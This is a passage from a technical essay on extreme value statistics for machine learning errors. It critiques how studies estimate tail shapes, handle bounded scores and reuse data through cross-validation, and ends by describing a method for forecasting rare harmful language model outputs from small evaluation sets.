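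With four degrees of freedom, the limiting shape is 0.25 but the coefficient of variation is exactly 1. The basic test rejected an exponential in only 38% of samples of 2,000, while a version also applied to the top half and top quarter of each sample rejected it in 98%. More data helped in this case only because the test was applied higher up the tail.

### When the bound is known in advance

Sometimes the definition of the error settles the sign. If developers score a classifier by one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer, no error can exceed 1. But an error of 1 is total failure, so it is more useful to know how often errors come close to 1, which the bound does not determine.

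Changing the error measure can also remove the bound. Suppose the chance that the error lies within d of 1 shrinks in proportion to d^a, which gives a shape parameter of −1/a. Many developers would instead report the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The chance that the log loss exceeds y is then proportional to e^(−ay), an exponential tail with no upper limit. The exponent a, which measures how common near-total failures are, now determines the scale parameter instead of the shape.

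For regression, Junike and Oesting infer from continuity that errors are bounded, but this does not give a value for the bound, which holds only for inputs within a fixed range. They trained their option-pricing network on volatilities from 0.05 to 0.55 and tested it from 0.1 to 0.5, because many machine learning methods do poorly near the edge of the training range. An error bound on the narrower range does not limit errors for contracts outside it.

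Even strong evidence that a tail is bounded may do little to locate its endpoint. Michelucci and Venturini conclude from a fitted shape of −0.33 that the errors have an upper bound. This is correct in their simulation, where the noise is bounded. The largest error of a linear regression in that simulation should be about 21.7, and one of their fits gives an endpoint of 21.9.

For gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the shape estimate on validation data was −0.065, with an interval from −0.102 to −0.001. The interval excludes zero, so the fit supports an upper bound on the error. If the location and scale stay at their fitted values, that bound is 13.5 at the estimate, 11 at −0.102 and 439 at −0.001, while the target values only range from −5 to 30.

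### A bounded tail that looks heavy

A tail can have a definite upper limit and still look heavy at every threshold the data reach. The standard example is the truncated Pareto distribution, a Pareto tail cut off at some value T:

P(error > x, given error > u) = (x^(−α) − T^(−α))/(u^(−α) − T^(−α)).

Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015) point out in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* that a Pareto distribution truncated at any fixed T has a limiting shape of −1. Just below T, the tail probability falls to zero almost in a straight line, as it does for a uniform distribution. Far below T, the T^(−α) terms are negligible and the distribution is practically a Pareto with shape 1/α.

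Whether the cutoff is visible in the data depends on the sample size. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, give the example of a file system that limits files to 4 gigabytes. They consider the expected number of values in the sample that would exceed the limit if it did not exist. When this number is close to zero, sums of the observations behave as if the tail had no limit. When it is large, they behave like sums of light-tailed values.

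Suppose the ambulance service discards the record of any call still open after three hours, so no recorded error can exceed 180 minutes, and that errors above 20 minutes follow a Pareto tail with α = 5, cut off at 180. Without the cutoff, the developers would expect 0.0008 errors above 180 minutes in 1,000 calls. The cutoff lowers the chance of an error above an hour by a relative 0.4%, leaving that chance at about 1 in 4,900.

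The earlier reciprocal-hazard formula gives a pre-asymptotic shape of 0.2 − 1.2(u/T)⁵. This is almost exactly 0.2 at 20 minutes and turns negative only above 126 minutes. One call in 236,000 lasts longer than that, so the developers would need about 12 million calls to get 50 that long.

A direct test for a cutoff takes nearly as long. Beirlant and colleagues describe one by Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska. Its p-value is exp(−k(u/max)^α), where k(u/max)^α is the number of exceedances expected above the largest observed error if the Pareto tail continued. No recorded error can exceed 180 minutes, so the test is certain to reject a pure Pareto once k(20/180)⁵ passes 3, which takes 3.5 million calls. The ordinary test of ξ = 0 would usually detect a heavy tail with 4,400 calls. Between these sample sizes, the developers would conclude that the errors are heavy-tailed. The limiting shape would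 actually be −1, but the heavy-tailed conclusion would be more useful for errors of an hour.

Building the known limit on the errors into the GPD would make the estimate worse, because a GPD with a distant endpoint is nearly exponential. With an endpoint of 180 minutes and an average excess of 5 minutes, the shape has to be −0.03 and the scale 5.2 minutes. The estimated chance of an error above an hour would then be 1 in 149,000, about 30 times too low.

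The cutoff matters much more when it lies close to the data. Beirlant and colleagues examined 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that each killed at least 1,000 people. A Pareto fit to the 21 deadliest gives α = 0.90, which implies an infinite average death toll. On a logarithmic plot, the data follow a straight line for a long way and then bend down, and a truncated Pareto with α = 0.43 fits this bend.

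### Toxicity scores that changed sign

Scores for language models can show the same pattern. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether the shape ξ distinguishes models that look alike on ordinary measures. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations. The Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

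Zhou wrote down the rules for a positive finding before the full runs. Two models were comparable only if their mean scores, and the averages of their worst tenth of scores, agreed within fixed margins. Each model also needed at least 500 exceedances and had to pass a goodness-of-fit test for the GPD. Its estimated shape had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved by two percentage points either way. For pairs that met these conditions, Zhou would report a difference in shape only if the 95% intervals did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

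Three apparent findings failed these checks. In one, a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916. The standard error of a difference between two shapes is (1 + ξ)√(2/k), or about 0.26 in the pilot, so the difference of 0.28 was barely more than one standard error. The GPD had passed the goodness-of-fit test in every pilot condition, so that test did not reveal the problem.

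The score's upper bound led to another false finding. With thresholds at the 95th percentile, the estimated shapes for the four models were between 0.91 and 1.21. A shape above 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. For the largest model, Mistral-Nemo, the interval was 1.12 to 1.30. When Zhou moved the threshold to the 99th percentile, the estimate for the same scores became −1.01, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75, so the two intervals exclude zero on opposite sides.

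The truncated Pareto explains how this can happen. Most toxicity scores are tiny, with averages around 0.003 for the smallest models, so the scores above the 95th percentile spread over a wide range and look heavy-tailed. Higher up, they cluster near the upper limit. Of Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of scores, 14% were above 0.9. Detoxify scored a fictional threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all between 0.995 and 0.998.

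Zhou's remedy was to replace each score s by its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile the GPD then passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models, with shapes from −0.18 to 0.00. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but much of this result comes from the transformation. Like the log loss, it gives an exponential tail to any score whose chance of lying within d of 1 shrinks like a power of d. A shape near zero for the logits is therefore little guide to how often a model produces extremely toxic text, which now depends on the scale σ.

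The last false finding came from the choice of threshold. The smaller Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed in shape by 0.139 on the logit scale at the 97th percentile, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair of models met the criteria at the other four thresholds. Qwen's shape estimate at the 97th percentile was the only positive one in its scan, and its estimates varied by about 0.17 from threshold to threshold, so the finding failed the stability check.

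None of the six pairs of models showed a difference in shape that met the rules. Five pairs differed too much in their averages or worst tenths to compare. The remaining pair differed in shape by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Zhou then scored the same completions by their improbability under another language model, a measure with no upper limit, and the GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model.

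This is good evidence that false tail shapes are easy to find, but weak evidence that the models' tails are alike. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models' tail shapes with 80% power takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each model, about twice as many as testing one shape against zero. The final comparison used the 99th percentile, which leaves 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. With 300, an ordinary test would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than a quarter of the time. Zhou also reports choosing the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data.

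### Imposing a negative shape

Junike and Oesting deal with the uncertain sign by building the bound into the estimator. Their method starts from an estimate of the endpoint, taken from *A general estimator for the right endpoint*. It takes the k errors from the threshold downwards and computes a weighted average of them, with slightly more weight on the larger ones. It then adds the gap between the threshold and this average to the largest observed error. With x* as the estimated endpoint, the shape is

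ξ̂ = average of log((x* − error)/(x* − u)) over the k exceedances.

Every exceedance is closer to the endpoint than the threshold is, so each logarithm is negative and ξ̂ must be negative. They prove that ξ̂ converges to the true shape if that shape is negative and x* is the true endpoint. In practice they use an estimated endpoint, which the proof does not cover.

The option-pricing network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and was trained on 100,000 contracts. In the 100 test sets, the estimated average excess over the threshold was 0.03 cents, almost the same as the value from all the sets combined. The estimated tail was reliable only for exceedance probabilities between 0.25% and 0.01%.

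At the upper end of that range, which is the threshold, the formula reduces to the share of errors above the threshold, 270 in 100,000, so this end doesn't test extrapolation. At the lower end, counting the ten or so errors in each test set gives a relative standard error of about 32%, while a maximum likelihood fit to 270 exceedances with a shape near zero would give about 25%. Within the range where it worked, the fitted tail could therefore be only slightly more accurate than a simple count.

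The imposed sign would be dangerous for the ambulance developers. If their errors follow an exponential tail with a mean excess of 5 minutes, the gap between the threshold and the weighted average of the errors just below it is about 1.7 minutes. The estimated endpoint is 39.7 minutes, and the estimated shape is about −0.3. The method would treat any error above that endpoint as impossible, although about one ambulance call in 1,000 would produce one. More data would not fix this while the tail still looks exponential, because the estimated endpoint stays about a third of the mean excess above the largest error. On average, about one new error in 1.4n would exceed that endpoint.

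### Ruling out a heavy tail

Gruffaz and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that ξ is zero or negative, because with a heavy tail the safety margin beyond the highest positive score might have to be so large that the classifier never clears anyone. To cover all but one in 1,000 exceedances, an exponential tail needs a margin of 6.9 times the mean excess, while a tail with a shape of 0.5 and the same mean excess needs 31 times. But the impracticality of a large margin isn't evidence that the tail is light. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the analysis should report that no useful cutoff exists.

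Their procedure tests ξ = 0 against ξ < 0 at the 1% level. If the test does not reject ξ = 0, the margin is the mean excess times −log(1 − Q), where Q is a confidence level they choose. At Q = 0.95, the margin is about three times the mean excess. If the test rejects ξ = 0, they use the same endpoint estimator as Junike and Oesting, which can give a much smaller margin.

The test uses roughly the √N highest scores, about 20 for the 400 to 500 positive cases in the larger datasets. With 20 values, a test of this kind based on ξ̂ would detect a shape of −0.2 about 4% of the time, so in practice the procedure mostly assumes an exponential tail. On the two small clinical datasets, removing the endpoint step changed nothing.

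They compared their method with many others on four datasets, using cross-validation, which tests a classifier on each part of the data in turn after training it on the rest. Their main score, where higher is better, was the number of negatives correctly cleared divided by the number of positives missed, with a minimum of 0.1 in the denominator. The table gives the best result in each group.

| Dataset | Records | Margin with Q of 0.9 or 0.95 | Margin with Q of 0.1 | No margin | Best competing method |
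|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption among Brazilian officials | 303,036 | 8,634 | 5,724 | 1,221 | 2,325 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 20,752 | 25,359 | 6,470 | 22,249 |
| Cervical screening | 858 | 39 | 28 | 65 | 37 |
| Unnamed cancer screening trial | 117 | 36 | 11 | 8 | 21 |

A large margin did best on the corruption data and in the unnamed trial, although the trial's score had a standard deviation of 21 across repetitions. On the fraud data, Q = 0.1 did best, which adds only a tenth of the mean excess. On the cervical data, a cutoff at the highest observed positive, with no extrapolation, beat every other method.

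These experiments cannot check the method's target rate, which is far below one missed case in N. Even if the classifier had missed none of the 428 positives in the corruption data, the 3/n rule would only bound the miss rate at about 1 in 140. Simulations could check the target rate, and Gruffaz and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions in each of several settings. The margin met their target for exponential scores when Q was at least 0.9, and it never missed a case for uniform scores. They did not simulate heavy-tailed scores, which their assumption excludes.

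A rough calculation for the ambulance errors shows the consequences of that case. A margin of three mean excesses puts the cutoff at 38 + 15, or 53 minutes. The chance of an error exceeding it is zero if the shape is −0.2, 1 in 15,000 if the shape is zero, and 1 in 2,600 if the shape is 0.2.

### Fixing the shape, imposing a sign or reporting every sign

Fixing ξ at zero makes the interval much narrower. With only the scale to estimate, the variance of log p̂ is about y²/k, where y is the distance above the threshold in scale units. For errors above 50 minutes, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 5 in each direction, instead of 41. Some methods for forecasting rare language model behaviour also assume ξ = 0.

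The narrower interval assumes that the shape is zero. For errors above an hour, its upper limit is about 1.5 per 10,000 calls. A tail with a shape of 0.2 and the same average excess gives a rate of 2.1 per 10,000, which is outside the interval, and the developers' test would usually fail to detect that shape. For Gaussian errors, assuming a shape of zero is cautious because it overstates the rate of large errors. Developers could therefore fix the shape at zero as a cautious estimate if they have good reason to think the tail of their errors is no heavier than exponential, but a test that fails to reject zero is not a good enough reason.

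Imposing a negative sign is justified when the bound is known and lies near the errors of interest. If the ambulance software capped every error at 45 minutes, the developers could rule out a 50-minute error without fitting anything. If the cap were three hours, they would learn almost nothing from it about errors of an hour, and using it in a GPD can do harm, as the truncated Pareto shows. A bound that follows only from continuity is even less useful, because nobody knows where it is.

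The safest default is an interval that allows for every sign of the shape parameter consistent with the data. The profile likelihood interval for errors above 50 minutes, from zero to about 16 per 10,000 calls, already does this. A developer deciding whether the model is safe enough mainly needs the upper end, and can use it without knowing the sign. Claiming that such errors cannot happen would require the whole interval to be zero, and 50 exceedances will not produce that.

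The developers can make the disagreement easier to act on by reporting error sizes instead of probabilities. With shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the error that one call in 100,000 exceeds is 45, 63 and 110 minutes, respectively. An emergency service can plan for a range of 45 to 110 minutes more easily than for a probability somewhere between zero and a small number. It can then ask how much harm a 110-minute error would do, and whether that harm justifies collecting the several thousand extra calls needed to detect a shape of 0.2.

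## Reused and mixed data: when the sample is smaller than it looks

Developers who cannot collect several thousand more examples may resample the ones they have. Suppose the ambulance team draws 200 of its 1,000 calls at random, notes the largest error, and does this 10,000 times. A GEV fitted to the 10,000 maxima will have a misleadingly narrow confidence interval, because the team still has only 1,000 calls and about 2,000 of the maxima are the same 38-minute error.

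### One dataset, many splits

Michelucci and Venturini reuse data in this way during validation. They retrain the model on each random split, record its largest validation error, fit a GEV to these maxima, and bootstrap the GEV's parameters. In a second version, they fit a GPD to all errors above a threshold.

Their synthetic data follow y = x² plus uniform noise between −5 and 5, with x also between −5 and 5. In each of 10,000 rounds, they generated 50 new training points and 50 new validation points, and fitted a straight line. They also fitted linear regressions to two real datasets, using 80% of the records for training in each split. The datasets are 442 diabetes patients with a disease progression score, and the 1,853 life expectancy records described earlier.

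| | Synthetic | Diabetes | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of each split | New data | Same 442 records | Same 1,853 records |
| Validation errors per split | 50 | about 88 | about 371 |
| Mean absolute error | 6.97 | 44.9 | 2.8 |
| Fitted shape ξ | −0.33 | −0.324 | −0.296 |
| 95% interval for ξ | not given | −0.330 to −0.320 | −0.308 to −0.287 |
| 95% level of the maxima, as printed | 27.4 | 177.2 | 25.6 |
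| 95% level, recalculated | 21.6 | 172.8 | 21.3 |

The recalculated levels for the real datasets come from the fitted parameters. For the synthetic data, the paper also gives a 95% level of 465.7 for the largest squared error. Squaring doesn't change which error is largest, so the 95% level for the largest error should be the square root, 21.6. A GEV with ξ = −0.33, μ = 18.1 and σ = 1.84 gives this level, while reversing the sign of ξ gives 27.4. The GEV with ξ = −0.33 also matches the paper's statement that the largest error stays below 18 in 35% of cases. The sign error in the life expectancy calculation therefore probably occurred here too.

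The synthetic example has a known answer. The best straight line is flat at 8.3, the average of x². Its largest error is 21.7, which occurs when x is 5 or −5 and the noise is +5, making y 30. Lines trained on only 50 points tilt a little, so some errors are slightly larger, but a level of 21.6 is still plausible, unlike 27.4.

The method suits this example because every round uses new data, so the 10,000 maxima come from 500,000 different validation points. *On the Disjoint and Sliding Block Maxima method* (2021) notes that the classical theory assumes the maxima are independent draws from a GEV distribution. The synthetic maxima come close to meeting this assumption, but those from the real datasets do not.

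### Fourteen records supply most of the maxima

The j-th largest error in a dataset is the maximum of a validation set when its record falls in that set and the j − 1 records with larger errors all fall in the training set. With 20% validation sets, this has probability

0.2 × 0.8^(j−1),

if retraining does not change the order of the errors. The largest error supplies 20% of the maxima, the next largest 16% and the third 13%. The top 14 records together supply about 95%. This number is the same for 442 records as for 1,853, because it depends only on the share of records in each validation set. With 10% validation sets it would be 29.

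Retraining reorders the errors somewhat. In a rough calculation for the diabetes data, a typical prediction moves by about 4 points from one training set to another, compared with a scale of 10.7 points for the fitted GEV. Patients with similar errors will therefore change rank, and the maxima will come from a few more records.

If the order were fixed, the 95% level of the maxima would be the largest error in the dataset, since that error is the maximum in 20% of the splits. The largest error among 200 new ambulance calls has a one in six chance (200/1,200) of exceeding all 1,000 earlier errors, but no error in a block drawn from the earlier calls can do so.

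Bootstrapping the maxima treats them as independent observations, so it measures only the variation between splits. The intervals for the real datasets are about as narrow as 10,000 independent maxima would give. Ten times as many splits would make them about three times narrower without adding any patients. As a rough guide to the real uncertainty, a GPD fit to 14 exceedances with ξ̂ = −0.324 has a 95% interval of about −0.68 to 0.03, which includes zero and is about 70 times wider than the reported interval.

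The paper's results show that the interval is too narrow. The block maxima and the threshold exceedances should have the same shape parameter, but the threshold fit to the diabetes errors gives −0.18, which differs from the block-maxima estimate by 14 times the width of the reported interval.

The threshold fit is based on even less data, because it uses only errors above 165. According to the fitted GEV, the largest error exceeds 165 in only 20% of splits. A single patient whose error was always above 165 would produce this result, because each patient is in the validation set 20% of the time. So would a few patients whose errors exceed 165 only after some retrainings. In both cases, the fitted tail mostly describes how the errors of one or a few patients change with the training data, and contains very little information about other patients.

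Michelucci and Venturini warn that small datasets make estimates of extreme events less reliable and lead to wider confidence intervals. The warning is correct, but their interval for the shape parameter is half as wide for the 442 diabetes patients as for the 1,853 life expectancy records.

### Averages gain more from extra splits

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance of a cross-validated average into a part due to the sample and a part due to the random splits. The spread between repeated runs on the same data estimates only the second part, which becomes a negligible share of the total as the dataset grows. The paper concludes that this spread is not a usable standard error.

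Extra splits can still improve the estimate itself. If v is the variance of the score from one split and c is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the average over K splits has variance

v/K + c(K − 1)/K.

More splits shrink the v/K term, but the variance never falls below c. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much extra splits improve estimates of average scores. In their simulations, 200 splits were equivalent to a single test set about 5 times larger for ridge regression and 15 times larger for the random features method. On real data, 20 splits were equivalent to up to 11 times as much test data.

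Part of this gain also applies to extremes. A single 20% split includes only a fifth of the records, so using every record for validation once gives five times as many large errors. After that, further splits mostly test the same difficult records with slightly different models. Overlapping blocks in a time series are a milder form of reuse, and Bücher and Staud report that estimates from them typically have only slightly lower variance than estimates from separate blocks.

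*Cross validation for rare events* (Aghbalou, 2022) gives a mathematical version of this limit for classifiers evaluated only on the most extreme inputs. If those inputs are a share α of n records, the error of the cross-validated estimate shrinks like 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of extreme records. The average error followed this rule in 10,000 simulations with 20,000 records each and ten-fold cross-validation. The theory requires a bounded loss, and the survey *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes the extension to unbounded losses as an open question.

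### Resampling records instead of splits

An interval that reflects the limited number of patients has to come from varying the patients. For the diabetes data, the steps are:

1. Draw 442 patients with replacement from the original 442.
2. Run the whole procedure on this new dataset, including the splits, the retraining and the GEV fit.
3. Repeat several hundred times and use the spread of the fitted shapes, or of the 95% levels, for the interval.

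Some patients will appear more than once in the new dataset. All of a patient's entries must go on the same side of each split, because otherwise the model trains on patients it later predicts and its errors look too small.

With 300 resampled datasets and 1,000 splits each, this takes 300,000 training runs, which is easy for linear regression but impractical for a large neural network. O'Connell and Speiser discuss a related method by Cai and colleagues, which gives the records random weights and reruns the whole procedure, but it also needs thousands of fits to keep simulation noise small. Cai's method estimates average performance, and a bootstrap for extremes has the further weaknesses described earlier.

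Using each record for validation only once takes less computation. Five-fold cross-validation gives 442 diabetes errors, one per patient, so the profile likelihood interval for a GPD fitted to the largest 22 would be based on 22 different patients. The errors are not quite independent, because the five models share much of their training data, but this matters far less than counting the same patients thousands of times.

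The ambulance developers don't need any of this, because their model is already trained and they kept all 1,000 calls out of training. Each call gives one error, and they can fit the tail to the 50 largest errors.

### What "95% of cases" covers

Michelucci and Venturini write that linear regression on the diabetes data will have an error below the fitted level "in 95% of cases". In the block analysis, as with the life expectancy data, the 95% refers to the largest error in a whole validation set, here about 88 patients, rather than to individual patients.

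If the errors are independent, the chance that one patient's error exceeds the level is 1 − 0.95^(1/88), or about 1 in 1,700. For the life expectancy data, with 371 records in each validation set, it is about 1 in 7,200. The same 95% therefore refers to errors about four times as rare in the life expectancy data, only because its validation sets are larger.

The threshold analysis includes only errors above the threshold, which was 15 for the synthetic data. The paper says the error is below 19 in 79% of predictions, but that percentage applies only to errors above 15. Only about 5% of the best line's errors exceed 15, so the error is below 19 in about 99% of all predictions. The paper's 95% level from the same fit is 21, and the error exceeds it in about 1 prediction in 430.

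Both readings make the model look worse than it is. To get a failure rate per prediction, a developer needs to divide the block-maxima result by the size of the validation set, as in the diabetes example, or multiply the threshold-exceedance result by k/n, the share of errors above the threshold.

### The heaviest tail in a mixture

Retraining for every split also mixes the errors of many different models. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023) study this mixture in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*. Each training set produces a model with its own error distribution, and the overall distribution is the average of these over all possible training sets.

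If any of the separate distributions has a positive shape, the mixture's shape is the largest of the separate shapes. If none does, the mixture's shape is zero or negative. A heavier tail eventually dominates a lighter one, however rarely it occurs. The proof assumes that the shape varies continuously from one training set to the next and that the tails do not begin arbitrarily far out.

One of their examples breaks the second condition by mixing exponential distributions whose rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so some have very large averages. Each exponential distribution has a shape of zero, but a value from the mixture exceeds x with a probability of about 1/x for large x. The mixture therefore has a heavy tail, with a shape of 1 and an infinite average.

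When data are mixed, the component with the heaviest tail may start to dominate only at levels that no realistic sample reaches. Haxholli and Lorenzi describe a mixture in which half the values come from a very heavy-tailed distribution and half from a Gaussian with a large mean. In a limited sample, all the largest values may come from the Gaussian, and a tail fitted to the pooled data then has the wrong shape.

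The proposed remedy, cross-tail estimation, fits a separate tail for each of many random training sets. For each set, it trains a model, divides the test errors into groups, estimates the tail shape in each group and averages the estimates. It then reports the largest average across the training sets, or "non-positive" if none is above zero.

In one experiment, 20% of the values came from a distribution with a shape of 1 and 80% from one with a shape of 0.5. A standard estimator could not recover the shape of 1 from 5,000 pooled points, but could from 50 million. Cross-tail estimation recovered it from 5,000. However, the method was given labels showing which distribution each value came from, and it had only two shapes to choose between.

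Taking the largest shape estimate across many training sets can overstate how heavy the tail is. Suppose 1,000 models all have exponential tails, so the true shape is zero, and each estimate uses 50 exceedances and has a standard error of 0.14. If the estimates were independent, the largest would be about 3.2 standard errors above zero, or 0.46, which would suggest a very heavy tail. The actual bias would be smaller because test sets from the same records overlap.

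Haxholli and Lorenzi recognise this problem and average over groups to reduce it. Their argument assumes that the number of exceedances used grows more slowly than the sample size, for example as its square root. Splitting the data into many small groups therefore uses more exceedances in total than keeping it as one large group. This lowers the variance, but it requires lower thresholds, which can increase the bias.

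They also applied the method to Gaussian processes, a type of regression model, on a time series with 10,000 examples, using 1,000 different training sets of 340 examples each. The estimated shape was much larger for models that overfitted, a pattern that pooling the data did not show. They estimated the shape of the tail of the predictions, which under their conditions is the same as that of the errors if it is positive. With the usual kernels, though, a Gaussian process trained on a fixed dataset makes bounded predictions, so no single model can have a positive limiting shape. The large estimates are better read as pre-asymptotic shapes, which may still be useful for spotting overfitting.

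Developers also need to decide whether they want the mixture at all. It describes what happens when someone trains a new model on new data, but the ambulance service's callers will experience the errors of one particular model.

### A rare group in the tail

A single model's errors can also be a mixture, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 45 of the 50 ambulance errors above 20 minutes come from ordinary calls and exceed the threshold by 4.4 minutes on average. The other five come from remote farms and exceed it by 10 minutes on average. Both groups have exponential tails, and the overall average excess is still about 5 minutes.

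A single exponential tail gives a 1 in 60,000 chance that an error exceeds an hour. The mixture gives about 1 in 10,000, and 94% of the errors over an hour come from the farms. The 50 errors would give little sign of the mixture, because their coefficient of variation would be about 1.1, well inside the range of 0.76 to 1.26 that del Castillo and colleagues found in simulated exponential samples of 50.

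Engineers who estimate how long a program can take to run have the same problem, since a rare hardware state can produce the slowest runs. Standard tests check whether a whole sample comes from one distribution, and they can miss a group that makes up 1% of the sample but most of its tail. Manau, Vilardell and colleagues proposed TailID, a method for finding such groups, in *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation* (2025).

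In one example, 99% of the values come from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and 1% come from a Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 3. The sample passed the standard tests, and an automatic method then chose a threshold below the rare group. The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fit had a heavy tail and gave levels more than three times too high at very small probabilities, while an exponential fit gave levels that were too low.

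TailID sets aside the largest 5% of the exceedances and fits a GPD to the rest, with a 99.99% interval for the shape parameter. It then puts the values back one at a time, from the smallest up, refitting each time. If the shape falls outside the previous interval, TailID flags that value and all larger ones as a separate group. If the group has more than 40 values, engineers fit the tail to that group alone. If it has fewer, they should run the program more times, or not estimate the tail if they can't.

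Manau and colleagues tested this on five artificial mixtures. In one, both groups were exponential, so the true shape was zero, and the rarer group supplied 3% of the values. The ordinary fit gave a shape of 0.55, but after TailID raised the threshold, the estimate was within 0.01 of zero. In three of the five mixtures, TailID flagged between 18 and 28 values. Manau and colleagues still fitted tails to these values, although they had too few by their own rule.

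They also timed 2,790 combinations of common AI operations on a chip for cars. Only 39 of these passed the standard tests. TailID flagged no values in 5 of the 39, up to 40 values in 9, and more than 40 in 25. So even samples that pass the usual checks can often contain a separate group of extremes.

Some of these may be false alarms, because TailID's interval is too narrow. It uses ξ²/k as the variance of ξ̂, which treats the scale as known, instead of (1 + ξ)²/k. With 500 exceedances and a shape estimate of −0.03, the 99.99% interval is only ±0.005. Putting back the largest of 500 exponential values typically moves the estimate by about 0.02, so an ordinary extreme value could trigger the alarm. This might explain a few flagged values, but probably not more than 40.

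The same formula makes the 40-value minimum look safer than it is. For a shape of 0.5, the paper gives a 99% interval of ±0.10 with 40 values, but the usual variance formula gives ±0.61.

TailID would not help the ambulance developers, because 5% of their 50 exceedances is two or three errors. Looking at the calls behind the largest errors is more useful. If several come from farms, the developers have a reason to suspect a separate group, and no test on 50 numbers could give them that reason.

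### Clustered items and changed inputs

Errors can also be related because the examples are related. The life expectancy data contain 1,853 records from at most 193 countries, so each country appears about ten times, in different years. If the model is badly wrong about one country, it will probably be wrong about it in most years, and the 14 largest errors could come from two or three countries. A random split also puts some years of a country in the training set and others in the validation set, so the errors may be smaller than they would be for a new country. Ambulance calls can be clustered too. Suppose the 1,000 calls came from 100 nights, ten from each, and that a snowstorm makes every prediction that night wrong by more than an hour. If the validation set contains no such errors, the upper bound on the share of bad nights is about 3 in 100, because the set has only 100 independent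 nights. Using n = 1,000 in the 3/n rule would give a bound ten times too low. Developers should therefore count and resample whole clusters, such as nights or countries, instead of single records. For data in time order, Manau and colleagues look for clusters with the extremogram, which estimates how often one extreme value follows another. It does not detect a rare group whose extreme values are spread out in time.

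A change in the inputs can make an interval wrong even if the validation calls are independent and come from one fixed distribution. In the farm example, farms account for 94% of the errors above an hour. If the service takes over a second rural district and the share of farm calls doubles, the rate of such errors rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,300, although the model's errors on each type of call have not changed. Michelucci and Venturini give the example of rainfall, which is distributed differently in winter and summer, so the theory does not apply to a block that covers both seasons. If a validation set was collected only in summer, more summer calls would narrow the interval around the summer rate, but the developers would need winter calls to learn how much higher the rate is in snow.

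## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from small evaluation sets

Language model developers face the same problem as the ambulance developers, on a larger scale. They might test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answers, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or three million harmful answers in a billion queries. A record of harmful and harmless answers also has no tail to extrapolate, just like a classifier's record of right and wrong answers.

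In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got around this by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a graded score. They fitted a tail to the highest scores in an evaluation set (their term for a validation set) and used it to forecast rare behaviours in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than that set. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

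### From yes or no to a score

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, written here as q because p already stands for the tail probability. A query with q of 1 in 10,000 and a query with q of 1 in a billion will almost certainly both pass a single test, but the first is 100,000 times as likely to fail. Measuring q reveals this difference even when every answer in the test is harmless.

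The forecast for a deployment of N queries, from an evaluation set of n, takes four steps:

1. Measure q for each evaluation query.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give the i-th highest an estimated tail probability of i/(n+1). Fit a straight line by least squares, log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a.
4. Extend the line to a tail probability of 1/N. This gives the score ψ = −(log N + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as q = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

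The formula in step 4 follows from the line in step 3. The paper's version has the opposite sign on b, which looks like a misprint.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has a q above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q above one in 10,000. The scores at these two levels are −2.63 and −2.22. Between them, −log q falls by a third, and because the line is straight, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a q above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. Even if the model never failed in the test, a deployment of a million queries should include about one that makes it fail more than 6.5% of the time.

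Jones and colleagues forecast three things from the extended line. Worst-query risk is the highest q among N queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a q above a chosen level, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of N queries once. It can be high even when no query has a high q, because many small chances add up.

### A shape fixed at zero

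A straight line on this plot means the tail is exponential, with P(score > ψ) = e^b · e^(aψ). The exceedances over any threshold on the line therefore follow a GPD with shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = 1/|a|, which is 0.176 in the example. The ten scores determine the scale and the position of the line, but the method assumes that ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues call it the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with ξ = 0.

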